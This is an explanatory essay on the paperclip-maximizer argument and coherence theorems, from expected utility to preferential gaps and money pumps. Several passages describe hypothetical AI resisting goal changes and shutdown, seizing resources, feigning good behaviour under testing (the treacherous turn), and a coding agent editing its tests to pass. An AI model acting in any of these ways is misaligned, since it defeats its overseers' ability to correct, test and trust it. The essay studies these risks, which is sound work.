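# Does the paperclip argument need an AI with a fixed utility function?

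## The paperclip argument and what it assumes about goals

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI far more capable than any human, whose only aim is to make paperclips. The AI destroys humanity because people and the things they live on are made of matter that could become paperclips. Writers on AI risk use the story to explain how a machine could cause a catastrophe without malice or malfunction.

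The paperclip story dates from the early 2000s, and most people tell it about a program with a goal written into it. Engineers now build AI systems by training large neural networks on examples and rewards, without writing down what goals the finished network should have. If the network has goals, it learned them, and they may change from one situation to the next. People disagree about how much of the argument depends on the goal being written in.

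### Two versions of the story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), first to argue that artificial minds need not share human motives. A superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Later in the paper, he used the example to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers got the goal system wrong. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI runs production at a factory and its designers have told it to maximize paperclip output, with the same result.

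Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival, gives a different version of the paperclip argument. Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credit him with first mentioning the idea, on a futurist mailing list. They report that many readers took the lesson to be "humans gave the AI the wrong goal", whereas Yudkowsky has since said he meant that humans aim for one goal and the AI's internal processes converge on another that looks arbitrary to us. He has written that the maximizer "does not come from a paperclip factory AI".

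In his sketch, a company is trying to teach a research AI something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely. The system is made of neural networks acting on the outputs of other neural networks, and some parts of it modify themselves. It seems to be learning good behavior because it has become good enough at modeling people to predict which answers they will approve of. As it grows more capable, its decision-making settles into pursuing a single utility function, which developed from some criterion that was once about, say, a reward counter on a chip. The arrangement of matter that scores highest on that function might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

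The objection that neural networks don't have goals written into them applies to the opening of Bostrom's versions of the argument, but not to Yudkowsky's, which starts from a trained network. The contestable step in Yudkowsky's version comes later, when a mix of learned habits turns into one unchanging goal that directs everything else.

### Goals, utility and training

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is to have paperclips, and getting steel and electricity is instrumental to that. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky gives the machine a very simple utility function, the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds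 each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

No agent can be sure what its actions will lead to, so it has to work with averages. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. An expected utility maximizer always picks the option for which this number is highest. If utility is just the number of paperclips, a 1% chance of a million paperclips (worth 10,000 on average) beats a guaranteed 5,000. The agent doesn't have to examine every possible action, Yudkowsky adds. It is enough that, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, it prefers the one it expects to yield more.

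No one installs a utility function in a neural network during training. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a piece of text into an output such as the next word. The parameters start out roughly random. In gradient descent, the training software measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would shrink the error, and moves them all a small step in that direction. It does this repeatedly. When there is no right answer to copy, engineers use reward. The network makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the adjustments make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training produces a policy, the full rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The reward is part of the training software, not the policy. The network may end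 up containing something that works like a goal, if that helped it score well, but this goal might match the reward or might only have coincided with it during training. A user can type a goal into a chatbot's instructions, but how the network responds to those words is also a result of training.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of paperclips, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capability does not fix goals. A very capable agent could have almost any final goal.
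2. For most final goals, it is useful to survive, to have resources and to keep the goal from changing.
3. A capable agent therefore pursues these things.
4. If it is powerful enough, its pursuit of them costs humans control over their future, and perhaps their lives.

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as the claim that an agent's intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition lets him avoid the old dispute over whether a fully *rational* being would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty that takes. Yudkowsky makes an intuitive case for the thesis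 in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If an alien credibly promised us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

The claim about useful means has an earlier source. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described a robot that plays chess. He argued that it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when switched off, and that it will try to break into other machines, because more computers would help it play. Without careful design, he said, it will act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called such tendencies drives, which his *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007)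 defines as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom renamed the idea "instrumental convergence", meaning that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. His formal statement combines two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. He says this implies the second, that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. The list above separates the two claims because a thing can be useful to a system that never pursues it.

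Survival is the simplest item on Bostrom's list. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Bostrom also argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from across the cosmos. He says it could use the surplus to build computers for better planning and ever stronger defenses, and self-copying space probes would let it gather the resources with little effort. He exempts agents without such technology from this argument and grants that rivals of similar strength complicate it.

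An agent will usually try to preserve its goal because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, would make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them. But an agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust its promises, or drop part of a goal that takes too much memory to store. Bostrom also observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, as when people decide to have a child expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

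The argument that humans would lose control needs a premise about the AI's power as well as its motive. John Danaher, who reconstructed the argument of *Superintelligence* on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), lists separately the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Humans also contain usable atoms and depend on resources the machine could use, so it would have both the means and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction. A summary on Econlib (2016) describes the reason as an opportunity cost, because leaving people alive means forgoing some paperclips.

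Bostrom argues that testing may not catch such a machine in time, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with unfriendly goals does best by behaving well until human opposition no longer matters, so safe and unsafe AIs would both behave well under test. Danaher found this plausible but troubling, because taken at face value it means that no amount of reassuring evidence could ever settle whether an AI is safe. He was unsure whether Bostrom accepted that.

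### What "a fixed utility function" bundles together

People who say the maximizer has a fixed utility function usually attribute four properties to it, and a system could have some of them without the others.

A goal is *explicit* if the system contains a distinct representation of it, which an engineer could in principle find and edit. A thermostat's setting is explicit in this sense, but most of a person's aims are not.

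A goal is *fixed* if the system pursues the same thing over time. An unchanging policy does not guarantee a fixed goal. A network whose parameters don't change follows the same policy from day to day, but that policy may lead it to pursue one thing in one setting and something unrelated in another.

A system's preferences are *consistent* if a single utility function can represent them. Omohundro's example of inconsistent preferences is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. No utility function can represent those preferences, and the person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel.

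Finally, the system may maximize *without limit*, so that no amount of success leads it to stop. This is the hardest of the four to pin down, because a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behavior. Suppose Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, gets utility 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. After it makes them, there is still a tiny chance ε that it miscounted, so its expected utility is 1 − ε. Another inspection, with a repair if needed, would reduce that chance to some smaller ε′ and raise expected utility by ε − ε′. This gain is tiny but positive, while stopping gains nothing. If nothing else enters the utility function, the agent keeps inspecting and keeps acquiring resources for more inspections.

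The conclusion depends on that "if". If each inspection lowers the agent's utility by *c*, the agent stops inspecting as soon as ε − ε′ falls below *c*. Another remedy is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95% sure it has met its goal. In a follow-up post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way humans find sensible. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of this. Katja Grace, in notes for a reading group on the book titled *Superintelligence 12*, suggests that risk aversion, short time horizons, and goals that are easy to fulfil should reduce an agent's desire for resources.

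The entries below are first impressions of where each part of the argument appears to depend on each property. They are based on the proponents' own arguments.

| Part of the argument | Explicit | Fixed | Consistent | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability does not fix goals | no | no | no | no |
| Survival is useful | no | for a while | no | no |
| Resources are useful | no | for a while | no | only for "as many as possible" |
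| Keeping the goal is useful | yes | no, this is the result | yes | no |
| The agent pursues all this | no | yes | yes | no |
| Humans lose control | no | yes | no | yes |

The orthogonality thesis doesn't require real AI systems to have fixed utility functions, because it is a claim about what is possible, and examples are enough to establish it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong can defend a narrower version of the thesis partly by pointing to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build in practice. This example doesn't show what real systems look like.

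The "yes" under *explicit* comes from Bostrom. In 2003 he wrote that the reasoning about goal preservation applies to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal. Humans, with their "state-dependent competing drives", may have no top goal, and for them the reasoning "need not apply". He therefore advised designers to give the machine an explicit goal, because a machine that started out friendly would then stay friendly. Consistency also matters in this row because an agent whose goals conflict can have reason to change some of them, as Bostrom remarks of people.

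A fixed goal matters most in the later rows. A machine that behaves well through years of testing so that it can act on its real goal afterwards must still have that goal when the testing ends. The last row also seems to require maximizing without limit, because an agent that could have enough might stop well short of taking everything.

The marks under *consistent* come mostly from Omohundro, who didn't regard the properties as assumptions about design. He said his argument applied to neural networks as much as to any other architecture. A system's goals might at first be implicit in an algorithm, but once the system could foresee modifying itself, it would have reason to make those goals explicit, protect them and remove its own inconsistencies. Bostrom was less convinced about removing inconsistencies, at least among beliefs, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker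 loses little by having beliefs that don't fit together. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics, which he summarized as showing that any agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls the resulting case for predicting how advanced AI will behave "surprisingly simple".

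## What it means to act as if maximizing a utility function

A common reply to the objection that no one writes utility functions into neural networks is that no one needs to, because only the pattern of a system's choices matters. On this view, if a system is capable enough to pursue its goals without waste, its choices will fit some utility function, and an outsider can use that function to predict what it will do, however it works internally. Similarly, a cyclist who keeps her balance steers as if she were solving equations of motion, even if she doesn't know them.

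### Reading utilities off choices

The mathematics behind this reply comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 proved the best-known representation theorem. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Theirs is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. There are four axioms:

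1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. (Some critics of the argument reject this one.)
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.
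4. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, provided that both gambles give the same thing the other 70% of the time. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, any expected utility maximizer satisfies the axioms.

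Suppose a delivery robot's trips can end in three ways, with the parcel on time, late or lost, and the robot prefers them in that order. We can set U(on time) = 1 and U(lost) = 0, because the top and bottom of the scale are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on a thermometer. To find U(late), we offer the robot a choice between a parcel that will certainly be late and a gamble that gets it there on time with probability *p* and loses it otherwise. Say the robot takes the gamble at *p* = 0.9, turns it down at 0.5 and is indifferent at 0.7. Then

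U(late) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

We can use these three numbers to predict choices we haven't tested. Suppose one route gives a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of losing the parcel, while another gives an 80% chance of arriving late and a 20% chance of losing it. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the robot takes the second route, whether or not it does this calculation itself. We can reach the same answer without using utilities. Independence lets us replace "late" with the gamble that the robot considers equally good, so the second route amounts to a 56% chance of arriving on time, which is better than 50%.

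This theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives a utility function that summarizes them. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes the agent likes, so a robot that preferred to lose parcels could satisfy all four. The theorem also covers everything the agent would choose at a single moment, including choices between lotteries it will never face, whereas people watching an AI at work see one long series of actions.

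### Yudkowsky's argument from waste

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a reason to expect a machine's preferences to obey the axioms even if nobody designed them to. He argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function gives up something it wants and gets nothing for it. Decision theorists would say that the agent is following a dominated strategy, which means that another strategy would do at least as well by the agent's own standards whatever happens, and sometimes better.

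One of his examples is a woman called Alice who trades fruit.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| She gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

No single value for an orange explains all these trades. The first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two. She ends up with the orange she started with and three fewer apples. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better to refuse every trade, however much she likes oranges.

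Alice's mistake involves no uncertainty. To show why probabilities matter, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, an experiment in which people's choices violate independence. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With U($0) = 0, the first preference means U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second means 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

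He then shows how someone with both preferences could lose money. A switch is set to A, and a coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. A now guarantees $1 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. The switch is where it started, and the player has spent two cents.

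The player loses the second penny only if they choose again after the toss. Someone who decided on B beforehand and stuck to that plan would pay one penny and get the gamble they wanted. But they would have to turn down a guaranteed million when they would rather take it. So an agent can violate independence and still avoid this particular loss, if it can stick to a plan.

Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He thinks the real case for expected utility rests on a difficult result called the complete class theorem. He also grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he adds that if a machine much smarter than us were going in circles because avoiding it was too hard to compute, we couldn't spot that either, so the machine would still look consistent to us.

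His example of a hospital administrator, Robert, illustrates the "as if". Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he spent $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child while turning down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such improvement is left, his spending fits a consistent price per life (apart from complications with options too large for his budget). Robert may never have thought of a price, and might find the idea offensive. He might simply rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else. Training could similarly adjust a neural network's parameters until the network stops wasting whatever its score depends on, without a utility function appearing among those parameters.

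### Every policy maximizes something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would look to us like an expected utility maximizer. But he argues that we can't infer anything from this about what it will do, because *every* system can be described that way.

His construction uses whole histories, meaning complete records of everything a system observes and does. Take any policy π, however stupid, and define a utility function over histories:

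U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π is certain to score 1, the highest possible score, so it maximizes expected utility. If chance affects what happens, following π throughout can lead to several different histories, and each of them scores 1. Shah uses the same idea but awards points for each action instead of for the history as a whole.

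One of his examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose that a random number generator drives its motors and that on one run it jerks left, right and right again. If we give utility 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences of three jerks, the robot has achieved the highest possible utility. If it had broken down after two jerks, we would have given the 1 to "left, right, broken" instead. A robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would have reason to protect its power supply, collect spare parts and stop people from unplugging it. The random robot does none of these things, although the two might look identical for the first few minutes.

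The twitching robot shows that a system can maximize a utility function without seeking survival or resources. Shah agrees that no one would build an advanced AI that only twitches, but that is because of what people want from machines, and he treats the argument that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate one. He makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. If we rate whole histories 1 or 0 and wrongly give a 1 to one in which somebody stubs a toe, the result is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense for systems with goals, where a small error in a goal can change everything the system aims for.

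Circular trades can also be reasonable if an agent has preferences over whole histories. Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wastes fuel if only the destination matters, but not if the driver enjoys the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such a loop to buying a return ticket, where the traveler pays to end up back where they started and doesn't feel cheated. It still argues that pressure towards consistency also pushes agents towards having goals. Another page from the same research group, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, points out that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. It isn't obvious that the twitching robot has any such preferences.

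### Restricting what the utility function can depend on

Defenders of the argument reply that Shah's utility functions are useless for prediction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to his post, accepts his reasoning as technically sound but argues that a system looks goal-directed if describing it as a maximizer is useful. That description isn't useful for the twitching robot, because nobody can write down its utility function without already knowing every jerk it will make. In Alice's case, assuming that she cared only about the fruit she ended up with was enough to show that her trades were a mistake.

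John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result of this kind in a very simple world. Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent sees the complete state of the world and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. Each possible final state *s* has a value *v*(*s*), and nothing earlier adds to or subtracts from that value. They ask which policies are optimal for *some* choice of values. If every final state had the same value, every policy would be equally good, so they exclude that case.

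The proof goes as follows:

1. Let V(*s*, *t*) be the best final value the agent can still reach from state *s* at time *t*. At the end, V(*s*, T) = *v*(*s*). At earlier times, V(*s*, *t*) is the highest V(*s*′, *t*+1) among the states *s*′ that the agent can reach in one step.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V available.
3. Suppose there are two situations in which the agent could move to either X or Y at time *t*, and the policy picks X in one and Y in the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice means that V(X, *t*) ≥ V(Y, *t*) and the second that V(Y, *t*) ≥ V(X, *t*). The two are therefore equal.
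4. From X, an optimal policy goes on to a final state worth exactly V(X, *t*), and from Y to one worth exactly V(Y, *t*). Those two final states must have the same value.
5. Each such conflict gives an equation between two final states. If the equations link all the final states together, the values must all be the same, and the policy is not optimal for any values that favor one outcome over another. If they don't, the final states fall into groups that the policy's choices put in order. Numbering the groups in that order gives values for which the policy is optimal.

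Suppose a robot in a building with three rooms, A, B and C, can move from any room to any other in one step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in A, it could finish in B or C but finishes in A, so *v*(A) must be at least as high as *v*(B) and *v*(C). The same reasoning applies when it starts in B or C, so all three values must be equal. Staying put is therefore not a way of pursuing any final outcome, and the theorem excludes it.

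With a small change to the policy, a utility function can explain it. If the robot stays put in A and B but moves from C to A, then *v*(A) = *v*(B) = 1 and *v*(C) = 0 explains everything it does. The robot acts as if it wants to be out of room C and doesn't care which other room it is in.

No one in this building offers the robot a trade or tries to cheat it. Wentworth and Lorell point this out because critics often say that a real agent would notice someone pumping money out of it and change its behavior. Critics also commonly object that real agents are never perfectly optimal. Wentworth and Lorell answer that if a policy is only nearly optimal, conflicting choices imply that two values are nearly equal, differing by no more than the policy's error.

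### What the toy theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that nothing before the final time counts. If rewards along the way also count, we can again make any policy optimal by rewarding the robot for each thing it does, by enough to outweigh the final outcome. This is Shah's construction in a new setting. In *Coherence of caches and agents*, a companion post by Wentworth, values likewise stop being arbitrary once only long-term utility counts.

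The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the current state completely. Wentworth and Lorell write that uncertainty about it "completely destroys the proof", and they would like a better theorem to derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values. An AI faces this kind of uncertainty in anything it does outside a board game.

The theorem also depends on a less visible assumption, raised in the comments on their post, that states don't record the full past. Suppose a robot can enter a building by a front door or a side door, and both lead to the same two prize rooms. A policy of going to room A from the front door and room B from the side door is optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable. But if the final state records which door the robot used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the policy can be optimal for a robot that prefers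 the first and dislikes the second. If every state includes a full record of the past, no two routes lead to the same state, and the theorem rules out no policy.

The physical world does keep traces of the past, so this could be a serious problem. One commenter answered that different routes do lead to the same endpoint, as far as anyone can measure. An agent that cares only what a ledger will show on January 1, 2050 could do whatever it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. This seems right for many goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips, since a paperclip is the same whichever factory made it. It is less clear for an AI trained to be honest or to follow instructions, because its trainers also care how it gets a result.

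Wentworth used to think resources were the restriction that mattered most. Engineers care about money, energy and computing time, and these are easy to measure, so they will train systems not to waste them. He still accepts that argument, but he now emphasizes distance in time and space. He argues that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over faraway things. The utility functions that fit most other systems are about nearby details.

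One commenter was not convinced that this leads to a dangerous maximizer. A system could usually prefer more of a resource to less, and plan far ahead, without trying to get as much of it as possible. The commenter also asked why we should expect building a superintelligence to produce one of the restricted set of alarming systems. The theorem can't provide a reason, because it assumes that the agent is doing the best it can for some final state.

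### Predicting a learned system

A trained network whose parameters no longer change is a policy, so it maximizes a utility function in Shah's sense. To predict anything from this, we have to say which outcomes the function depends on, and we can learn that only from how engineers trained the network or from observing what it does.

Sometimes that evidence is good. Suppose engineers train a coding agent by checking only whether the finished program passes its tests. An agent that keeps making a change and undoing it will run out of time and score badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. We can then expect the agent to choose fairly consistently between finished programs on similar tasks. Someone who knows what a good program looks like can predict a lot about the agent's final program without knowing how the agent will write it. Researchers can test this consistency in the way the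 toy theorem requires, by starting the same network from many different half-written programs and checking whether it keeps favoring the same results, which would be hard to do with a person.

But the choices we observe will fit many utility functions, and those functions can imply different choices in cases we haven't observed. If Robert accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and is never offered anything in between, his behavior fits a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, so we can't tell what he would do at $550,000. In the same way, the coding agent's record might fit both "write a program that works" and "make the tests pass", which would lead to different actions once it gets permission to edit the tests.

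The same network might pursue something unrelated when a user asks it for medical advice. We can still give it a single utility function by counting the setting as part of the outcome, but we then lose predictive power, as we did when the robot's final state recorded which door it had used. The function we fit might also exist only in our description. Bostrom's argument that a machine will protect its goal was about machines with an explicit goal, and a network can choose consistently among finished programs without containing an explicit goal.

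## Whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI risk usually cite to support Yudkowsky's argument from waste. He argued that none of them shows that an agent must act like an expected utility maximizer to avoid waste. Some are only about beliefs, and the others assume completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If Thornley is right, a very capable AI could avoid waste without acting as if it were maximizing a utility function.

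### What the cited theorems assume

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates completeness or another axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that derives both the agent's utilities and its probabilities from its preferences. It also assumes completeness.

Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can arrange a guaranteed loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 and get back $1. But someone whose beliefs obey the rules of probability can still have any preferences at all, including incomplete ones.

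The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought the real case rested on, comes closest to showing that avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences. It concerns rules for choosing actions based on observations. A rule maximizes expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities to the possible situations, if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. But to compare rules this way, we must already be able to rank the results of any two actions. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent without them would lose anything.

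Thornley thinks the mistake goes back to Omohundro, who argued that preferences shouldn't be circular and then treated this as if it put all the options in order. Preferences can avoid circles and still leave some options unranked, just as a family tree has no circles, since nobody is their own ancestor, but doesn't rank cousins against each other.

Some critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid defeating its own purposes. One of them proved a small result of this kind about an agent that has a price for moving from any situation to any other, where a negative price means that it wants compensation. The result assumes that the agent never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must then demand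 compensation to go from Z back to X, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. Completeness comes from the assumption that the agent has a price for every move, as the critic had acknowledged. By the end, Thornley and the critic agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious error. The name matters much less than whether an agent without complete preferences has a reason to acquire them.

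### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, so completeness is not trivial. When an agent has to choose and doesn't reliably take one option, it seems natural to call it indifferent, but a small bonus can reveal the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. But if they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it. They have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options.

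No utility function can represent these preferences. The egg and the egg plus a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, and therefore the same utility as each other, but the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

Gaps in preferences arise easily when an agent cares about several things but has no exact weights for them. In one of Thornley's examples, a person scores careers for love and money. Accountancy gets 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accountancy job gets 0 and 11, and music gets 10 and 0. The person's weight for love could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weights for love and money add up to 1.

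| Weights | Accountant | Better-paid accountant | Musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love 0.4, money 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Love 0.6, money 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |

The better-paid accountancy job beats the other one on both rows, so the person prefers it. Neither accountancy job beats music on both rows, and music doesn't beat either of them on both rows.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes.

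Researchers can look for gaps in an AI's preferences without settling whether it has feelings. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) count an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. By this definition, a network has a gap between the egg and the album if it sometimes picks each, still does so when the egg comes with a dollar, but always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

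### A money pump and a way out

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B.

1. A trader offers to swap A for B. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept.
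2. If it accepts, the trader offers to swap B for A−. The agent has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

An agent that accepts both offers has paid a dollar for an egg it already owned. But its preferences don't force it to accept both, because it merely has no objection to each swap. Omohundro's driver, by contrast, wants to go to each next city.

Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it won't accept A−, so it keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between B and A−. The gambler in Yudkowsky's coin-toss example, by contrast, could stick to a plan only by acting against a preference.

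Even in a longer series of choices, the policy doesn't force an agent that looks ahead to take something it likes less. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C, where it prefers B. The policy rules out B only if B is worse than A. In that case C, which is worse than B, is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would therefore have kept A, since both alternatives were worse.

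This proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one. Without that knowledge it might do badly, but because of its ignorance rather than its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts Thornley's argument and concludes that an agent can be rational without being representable as an expected utility maximizer.

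### Gustafsson's precaution

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had already seen that the egg-and-album trades don't force a loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he constructs a series of trades that does, provided the agent avoids any later choice that might leave it with something worse than it can have now and can't leave it with anything better.

The agent again starts with the egg. It gets up to four offers, and accepting one ends the trading.

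| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines | What the precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album | Accept |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Album | Either |
| 3 | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 | Accept |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Egg | Either |

The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has a gap and so might accept or decline. Declining the third offer could therefore leave it with the album minus a dollar, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept the third offer and take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, where it again has a gap. Declining the first offer could therefore cost it two dollars instead of one, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus a dollar. So it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar, although it could have kept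 the egg without paying by declining all four offers.

An agent following Thornley's policy doesn't need the precaution. After declining the egg minus a dollar, it will never accept the egg minus two dollars, and after declining the album, it will never accept the album minus a dollar. It ends up with the egg or the album.

Gustafsson objects that such an agent lets the past influence it. He assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice, so an egg the agent has already given up should not matter. This has some appeal as a view about what rationality requires, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines, because engineers could train an AI to remember what it has turned down and use that to settle choices where it has no preference. The precaution is also strange in some cases. Someone who can't rank apples against bananas would have to take the banana now,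 because waiting for the apple carries a tiny risk that they will choose a slightly bruised banana instead.

Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and another might pay the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, but neither suffers a guaranteed loss.

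### Whether an agent would fill its own gaps

Wentworth once argued that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless, but he and Lorell take the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change it only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
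|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

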